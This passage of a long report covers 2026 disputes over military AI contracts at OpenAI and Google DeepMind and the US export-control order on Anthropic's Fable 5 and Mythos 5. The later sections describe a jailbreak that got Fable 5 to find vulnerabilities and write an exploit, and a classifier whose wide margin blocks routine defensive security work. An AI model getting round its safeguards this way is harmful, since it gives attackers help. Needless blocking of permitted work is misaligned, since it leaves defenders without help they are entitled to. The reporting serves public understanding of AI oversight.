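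OpenAI repeated its three red lines in a statement of national security principles on 8 July and said it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September it told The Intercept that its signed agreement contains all three red lines. OpenAI has not published the agreement in full, and neither it nor the Pentagon has disclosed whether a classifier or a cleared researcher has ever stopped a military use.

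## Google's classified contract and a safety researcher's attempt to stop it

Google accepted "any lawful" terms for classified work in April 2026, two months after OpenAI did. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, spent those two months trying to prevent it. He resigned in June and described the campaign in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an unusually close account of how a safety researcher can try to change a company's response to a government.

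It also comes from one person, Turner, who is angry with the people he describes. He quotes no private conversation without permission and warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private exchanges. Some of the account has outside support. The New York Times reported on his petition, his proposal is public, and he recorded the conference session he complains about.

### Project Maven and the promises Google dropped

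Google employees had won a similar dispute in 2018 over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help find targets. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to International Business Times UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Google let the contract lapse, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

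According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, has said that Google's 2014 agreement to buy the company barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist during the 2026 dispute, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

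Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He also said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. Turner replied that a company that decides case by case has committed itself to nothing in advance. Hassabis's reasons may justify removing the bans, but they don't support his claim that the principles stayed the same.

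### Emails, a chat channel and a petition

Turner's campaign began with a different government customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026, its officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department and wanted it to stop. He didn't expect a mass petition to work, because Google had already ignored a large one on the same issue. He thought losing a few people it couldn't replace would trouble the company more than losing 100 ordinary engineers.

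He settled on Dean, who was then helping to lead Gemini, Google's main AI model, and had criticised immigration enforcement on X. Turner messaged him in February. Dean suggested emailing Hassabis, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

Before they met, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. On 26 February, Turner wrote in an internal DeepMind channel that Google was reportedly close to accepting "all lawful use" for classified work, as it already had for unclassified work. He asked colleagues how to make sure the company's AI principles survived this kind of pressure. More than 125 of them reacted with a heart.

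Turner knew that some senior people read the channel, so posting there let him put arguments to them without presuming to write to them directly. He could also see from the reactions who agreed, and he contacted those colleagues privately about a petition asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed the red lines Anthropic had drawn. About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. The petition's demand on surveillance covered only Americans, which was meant to improve its chances. Turner now regrets this concession, which came before any negotiation had started.

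Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that leadership shared his concerns and wouldn't sign the contract. Turner wrote a memo predicting that Google would sign, citing its government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and the weakening of its principles. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers.

### The IASEAI poll

Turner also sought support outside Google. When the ultimatum became news, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and Turner had worked in his lab. By Turner's account, Russell agreed that day to seek a vote of the association's members and to approach other well-known researchers. Turner himself asked Yoshua Bengio, whose office declined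 to make a statement and gave no reason.

At the closing session on 25 February, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". He said IASEAI was "likely to be polling" its members on whether to defend Anthropic's right to refuse some uses of its software. He said that whether Google and OpenAI should take the same position was "up to them". Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement. Nitzberg said the association would ask its members' opinions, and Russell said they would try to hold an online poll "if we have time".

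IASEAI held no poll and issued no statement. Nitzberg had texted Turner that voting would close on Thursday night, but on Thursday he said the association would have to act after Anthropic's Friday deadline. According to Turner, Nitzberg later said that IASEAI didn't know which principle to cite, that joining the news story had "pros and cons", and finally that Anthropic had made its own statement, so IASEAI no longer needed to make one. Turner kept asking for help, including private introductions to decision-makers at Google. He says his message of 30 March got no reply.

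Neither Russell nor IASEAI appears to have responded publicly to this account. Russell's promise was conditional, and two days is very little time for a membership organisation to agree on a position, but neither explains the lack of a statement over the following two months, when Anthropic's lawsuit was under way and Google still hadn't signed. Another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute (2026), published a statement on the day of the deadline in which its chair, Max Tegmark, praised Anthropic's position and called on all AI companies to follow it. Google signed anyway, so a similar statement from IASEAI might not have made much difference.

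### The employees' amicus brief

Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, and the non-profit Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief from AI professionals. Turner paraphrased the brief as saying that its signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors but, as experts, considered its technical and policy concerns legitimate. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, including eight whom Turner recruited. He also asked Dean, who signed. This seems to be the brief from 38 employees that Judge Rita Lin cited when she ruled for Anthropic in August.

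Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting that the company file a brief too. He argued that if the threat against Anthropic stood, officials could use the same threat against Google in every future negotiation. Google didn't file one, but Microsoft did.

Dean went further in public than any other Google executive, but supporting another company's lawsuit did not limit which contracts Google could sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who praised Turner's campaign in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, asked readers not to focus their blame on Dean when so many others had done nothing.

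### Two standards and a review body

Turner wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. Turner expected Pichai to ask what it would take to keep Dean, so he used vacation days to write a 25-page answer. He later published a version for any AI company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It sets two standards for AI supplied to the military, intelligence agencies, police and immigration authorities.

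The first standard bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless a human exercises appropriate control over each attack. An identifiable person must judge each target, including the danger to civilians. A system violates the standard if it recommends targets too quickly for anyone to assess them properly, even if an officer formally approves each one. The standard allows defences against incoming missiles, logistics, and most intelligence analysis.

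The second standard bars the company's AI from building profiles of individuals out of bulk data unless investigators already have specific grounds to suspect each person. It covers data bought from brokers, so an analyst couldn't use purchased location records to identify protesters who weren't already suspects. The analyst would also need a judge's approval for each person in the United States and each American abroad. The rules for foreigners abroad are looser, particularly in war zones.

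A seven-person Defense AI Review Body would check contracts against both standards. The company's chief scientist would appoint its members. At least four would come from AI research and two from teams that work on government sales or deployment, and one would come from outside AI, such as a lawyer or ethicist. Two or three would have security clearances and would give the others unclassified summaries of secret contracts.

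If the company wanted to sell a model for recommending targets, the body would have ten working days to review the contract before it was signed, and could take ten more. If it found that the contract broke a standard, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could override the finding, and they would have to explain why in writing. If the body still disagreed, the override would be counted in a yearly report to all employees who work on AI. Five of the body's seven members could send a dispute over targeting to a board committee, while a dispute over profiling would need six. Employees could ask whether their project had been approved over the body's objection and, if so, refuse to work on it.

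Turner designed the body without the power to block a contract so that executives would find it easier to accept. Its influence would depend on leaders not wanting their staff to see how often they had overruled it. To stop a company from quietly abolishing the body, he required 30 days' notice to employees before any change to it, along with disclosure of unresolved findings. These protections are stronger than those of most internal committees, but a chief executive willing to annoy employees could still sign any contract.

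The technical conditions would have been harder for the Pentagon to accept. Any use related to either standard would have to run on a system the company could monitor, update and suspend. On a network cut off from the company, the government would get only models built for narrow tasks such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible. Under the framework, the company would also refuse contracts whose secrecy rules would prevent this monitoring.

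Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that if it had shown independence earlier, it might have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic. A common front would have hurt the Pentagon more than Anthropic's refusal did, but OpenAI had already signed by March.

### How the proposal stalled

Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner doesn't say what else they discussed. After a week of trying to get the proposal to Hassabis through managers, Turner messaged him directly on 1 April.

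Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they didn't respond until he followed up, and then one of them referred him to more junior colleagues. The junior staff seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. He went back to the two senior staff, pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline for new contract language was in early July, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They never gave him an assessment.

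A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. The junior staff's enthusiasm fits that description, but the spokesperson's reply doesn't show that anyone with the power to adopt the proposal considered it. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

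### The letter to Pichai and the contract

On Monday 27 April, employees sent Pichai an open letter urging him to reject all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". DeepMind staff coordinated the letter. According to *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, more than 560 people had signed, about two-fifths of them from Google's AI division and a similar share from its cloud business. More than 18 of the signatories were senior staff, including vice-presidents.

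The total later passed 600. Turner also signed, although he disagreed with banning all classified contracts. His own proposal would have allowed some.

Within a day, news reports said that Google had signed. Turner learned of it at 11.45 p.m. in a group chat, and he says Google never announced the deal internally. The reported contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Three other terms determine how much control Google keeps, as quoted by Turner from the press:

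- The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Legal experts told Fortune that the first term, though it reads like a red line, places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's lacked even that. He also read the clause on filters as requiring Google to remove a safeguard that prevents a lawful use (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The published parts of OpenAI's contract contain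 no such requirement, though the unpublished parts might.

The filter clause affects safety staff most directly. They build the settings that the government can now ask Google to change, so the contract could require them to undo some of their own work.

Turner has another objection, which would apply even if the military obeyed every law. Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it is deceiving its users. He expects DeepMind to rely heavily on this method to show that future models are safe. But he believes that Google's models will run on isolated military networks, where Google's staff can't see the reasoning and the military may have nobody trained to check it. He is partly guessing about the technical arrangement. OpenAI's contract at least provides for safety researchers with security clearances, though their powers are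 unclear.

Google defended the deal in a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokesperson said in May that the company still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google could therefore point out that most of its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that the government had punished the one company that refused.

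### Whether the staff had any effect

The best evidence that employees influenced the negotiations comes from the Pentagon's side. In March, The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven. A former official said the Google signatures on the amicus brief added to these concerns, and that some in the administration feared the company could "bow out again". Turner, who recruited Dean and almost half of the DeepMind signatories, concludes that he probably made the Pentagon more hesitant.

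That seems plausible, but the doubts didn't prevent the deal and may have made its terms worse. A customer that fears its supplier will withdraw under pressure from staff has good reason to insist on a contract that gives the supplier no veto. The Pentagon got such a contract, though no public evidence shows that it reasoned this way.

Google's exit from a drone contest is better evidence that internal objections can work. The company had entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner's campaign played no part in this, because he didn't start campaigning on Pentagon contracts until two weeks later.

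Reviewers could judge the contest because it had a stated purpose. Under the classified contract, the Pentagon can use Gemini in new ways without telling Google, and an ethics review can't assess uses Google doesn't know about. This is Turner's most persuasive objection to Hassabis's test of weighing benefits against harms, since Google won't know enough about either.

Turner's claim that Dean could have stopped the deal is much weaker. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding limit. But Pichai might have let Dean go, or the Pentagon might have refused to accept any limits. Pichai tried to keep Dean and three colleagues, but they left in August to found a company. Turner added a note welcoming Dean's departure, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the contract.

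Turner and Hassabis also disagree about what kind of influence is worth having. Hassabis once tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis told his biographer that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that he had decided to build trust within Google so that he would be "at the table" when safety questions arose. Turner answers that an executive at the table faces the same pressure as a board member, has company shares and friendships to protect, and has no duty to tell anyone what he decided.

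The contract supports Turner's criticism, because Hassabis's position at Google led to no binding limit that outsiders can see. It is less clear that a formal structure would have done better, because Anthropic's refusal came from its chief executive, not a review committee, and the review body Turner proposed would have left the final decision to Google's executives.

### Why 2018 was different

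The 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted by Nolan. That is about one in 200 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees, and the 2018 petition had several times as many signatures. But many staff may not have known about the letter or the deal, because Google had said little about either.

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. She also said Google had learned from the earlier protest and closed its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made organising harder. Turner's experience partly supports her account. He used a channel limited to DeepMind and then recruited people one by one, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels.

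The government's position had changed too. In 2018 Google could abandon a single contract without much harm to its other business, but in 2026 it had just seen the Pentagon try to cut a competitor off from the entire defence industry for refusing these terms. Google could also replace the revenue from Maven more easily than it could repair relations with an administration that buys its cloud services and is pursuing it over antitrust. Turner lists these pressures himself, and they may explain the outcome better than any lack of courage in Dean or Hassabis.

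### The union bid and the resignations

DeepMind employees in London tried to regain some leverage through a union. In early May they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, which would represent about 1,000 staff. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid. DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, and Google replied that the request was at a very early stage and that there had been no vote to unionise.

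The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The last two demands resemble parts of Turner's proposal, but a recognised union could bargain for them collectively. The CWU said its campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Turner had rejected strikes as ineffective and relied on persuading one executive.

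Turner left on 9 June without another job lined up. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned over the company's military ties. *Management has lost its moral compass* (Business Today, 2026) reports that he described himself as a pacifist and complained that nobody inside Google was debating or communicating the Pentagon deal. The same article says Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, left for a similar reason, but Turner's essay describes Kirsch as a current employee.

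Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, resigned in October over the company's existing military contracts rather than speculative fears about AI, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had earlier told Bloomberg that Google responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. EconoTimes relayed a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to.

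Several other changes at DeepMind that year may have had causes other than the contract. Google has transferred about 90 responsibility staff out of DeepMind. In August it announced Dean's departure and a change in Hassabis's role on the same day, and said the two moves were unconnected. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, was to run the unit and report to Pichai. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed the protests over the Pentagon deal among DeepMind's recent troubles, along with a model that was months late and the loss of senior researchers to competitors. Any of these could have contributed to the reorganisation. Only employees who publicly cited the military contracts can confidently be said to have left because of them.

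## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on Claude, but in June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to get stronger ones. The order is the clearest case of a government directive changing a safeguard, because it led Anthropic to block something it had called routine defensive work.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the public version, with heavy safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

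On Friday 12 June, the department barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. The department let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### From Amazon's report to the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

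Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday 11 June. The government had asked for Amazon's feedback, according to a person familiar with the company's discussions cited in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and chief of staff Susie Wiles were discussing what to do. A White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

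Government officials and Anthropic describe the next few hours differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that other officials called the order a last resort after hours of trying to get Anthropic to cooperate. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it.

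Amodei joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. He asked for more time and information but didn't commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

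In both accounts, officials wanted the model withdrawn and Anthropic didn't agree. They differ only on whether Anthropic also refused to fix it. Anthropic could hardly have finished a fix within 90 minutes, since it spent much of the next two weeks on one. But it could have paused Fable 5 for the weekend while it studied the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the order.

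The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Semafor later reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that tried Fable 5 once a minute. His post about the statement (Willison, 2026) records the cut-off at 9:59 p.m.

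### How an export order reaches people inside the country

Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, called a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country. If the government controls a model in this way, letting a Canadian engineer on a visa use it in Anthropic's San Francisco office counts as exporting it to Canada. Anthropic needs a licence to give her access, but not to give an American colleague access. Permanent residents are normally exempt, but Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which leaves their position unclear.

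Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm also warned business customers that a foreigner can reach a controlled model without logging in. For example, a company's coding tool might automatically send a foreign contractor's work to the model.

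The order barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. With a few months' notice, it might have built such a check and kept serving Americans.

### Foreign staff and evaluators abroad

The order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that it affected the company immediately, because many foreign-born staff need Anthropic's models for their work. No one has reported how many of them worked on safety, which projects stopped, or whether their American colleagues kept internal access.

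The order may well have slowed the safeguard repairs the government wanted. Researchers repair a safeguard by trying attacks on the model and studying its responses, and the order barred foreign researchers from using either model. No public account mentions an exemption for them.

The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The controls lasted only 18 days, too short a time to test his prediction.

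The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order covered foreigners outside the United States, so the institute's British staff presumably lost access to both models on 12 June. It has not been reported whether they were running tests at the time or whether Anthropic sought a licence for them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban also applied to cyber defenders in allied countries.

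Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to get Mythos 5 back. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to more Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although it gave access to similar US organisations, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had no access either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

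The June order had ended by then, so it can't be the legal reason. It may have made Anthropic more cautious about foreign access, but only the timing suggests this. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more restrictions of this kind because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same thing. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and said that many models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the code for exploiting the single vulnerability, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

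Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her the paper. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that ordinary defenders ask. In a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and that its findings should never have triggered an export control. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she has put her own reputation at risk by stating it publicly. The Stack reported that more than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. If Moussouris was right that no other outside expert had read the paper, the signatories were relying on other people's descriptions of it.

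The comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it doesn't fully answer the government's worry. A security official would also want to know whether the same technique could get Fable 5 to find flaws that no weaker model can. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

Officials told Axios they didn't consider other companies' models a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On that view, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's. This was a fair reason for caution while the facts were unclear. It is harder to see why the order included Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

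Anthropic had also contributed to the alarm by saying in April that the first Mythos model was too risky to distribute widely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

### Objections to how the government acted

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, the leading companies could release almost nothing new.

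Former officials from two Republican administrations also criticised the order. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was simply extremely hawkish. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. This gives Sacks's denial some support, since it suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, though only Anthropic received an export order.

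Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He contrasted the order with the administration's permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted that the order was also in tension with a programme Trump had created in July 2025 to sell American AI systems to allies.

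Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. That would be a serious problem, because officials depend heavily on the companies for information. The order could also discourage outside researchers from reporting jailbreaks to the government, because after June they have to consider that officials might respond by shutting down a product used by millions of people.

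Anthropic strengthened a safeguard and the controls ended within three weeks, so the administration's supporters could argue that the pressure worked quickly. But officials also said that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release, which one person familiar with the matter described to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required a company to get approval before releasing a model.

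### The new classifier

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

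The figure applies only to one technique. It doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on it or other jailbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. This happens because the company sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin".

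As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask Fable 5 about computer security and ten of them are attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier might stop eight attackers and 30 honest users. With a wide margin, it might stop all ten attackers but also 200 honest users. Stopping the last two attackers would block 170 more honest users because those attackers' requests look so much like ordinary work.

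The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. A weak one may get past the classifier but unlock only tasks that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were of this kind. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unlock a specific dangerous task, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of them. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

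In a later post, Anthropic explained which requests it wants the classifiers to block. Fable 5 should refuse to help with malware, sabotage, and work such as writing exploits, even though legitimate security testers also do such work. It should help people write secure code and fix simple flaws. Requests to find vulnerabilities that other models can already find fall in between, and Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests.

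Fable 5 already had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and some security professionals had complained that it blocked routine defensive work. The new classifier added to this problem, and defenders who rely on Fable 5 get a worse answer when it blocks their requests. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the classifier probably gave the public little protection, because attackers can use those models instead.

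According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The company was summarising their conclusions and had an obvious interest in reporting praise. If the summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led it to issue the order.

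FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many AI companies, has provided some independent evidence on the new safeguards. It tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but that it broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It published these results four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so they don't show whether the original safeguards were adequate.

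The export-control order is the most likely reason that Anthropic accepted more false alarms to block the behaviour that the bypass unlocked. The company considered that behaviour low-risk, so it had little reason of its own to make that change. Anthropic might still have fixed the bypass without an order, since the technique got through a barrier that was supposed to stop it.

### Who negotiated the settlement

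Technical staff had a larger role here than in the Pentagon dispute. Nolan reported that senior technical employees travelled to Washington on the weekend after the order to meet White House officials. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. Amodei took a "hands-off role", which people familiar with the talks said had reduced friction.

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", writing that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5, which remained restricted for four more days.

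Bloomberg's reporters couldn't establish what Anthropic had to do to get the partial clearance. The government withdrew the controls once it had a new classifier to test, which suggests that the safeguards staff gave management something useful to offer. It isn't known what those staff advised on 12 June, when Amodei was deciding whether to pull the model.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

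To see how it works, imagine that a researcher finds a way to make a model discover unknown flaws in one manufacturer's office routers. No other public model or tool can find these flaws. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | The router jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | High: it speeds up even expert attackers |
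| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Low: it finds several flaws, but only in one company's routers |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Medium: it needs some careful prompting and several retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Low: it took months to develop, and the researcher told only the model's maker |

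The developer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. For the router jailbreak, the low scores for breadth and discoverability would partly offset the high score for capability gain. The developer can then raise the level but not lower it. Here, it might raise the level because the routers are widely used and one of the flaws is critical.

If a free model can find the same flaws a year later, the capability gain falls to zero. Scoring then stops and the jailbreak drops to level 0, even though the first model behaves as before. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before anyone else would have been serious, but any scanner can detect it today.

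The bypass that Amazon found would apparently also rate level 0, by Anthropic's account of its tests. That result favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale, but the principle is sensible because blocking one model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It is harder to decide who should measure the capability gain. On 12 June the government trusted the National Security Agency's view of Amazon's findings, and Anthropic trusted its own tests. A shared scale wouldn't have resolved that disagreement unless both sides also accepted the same tests.

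Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor, but observed that Anthropic was trying to write rules for the whole industry. People who report jailbreaks have a more practical complaint. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act.

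A common scale could reduce the arguments about severity. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also said it would set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it invited researchers to submit Fable 5 jailbreaks through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne.

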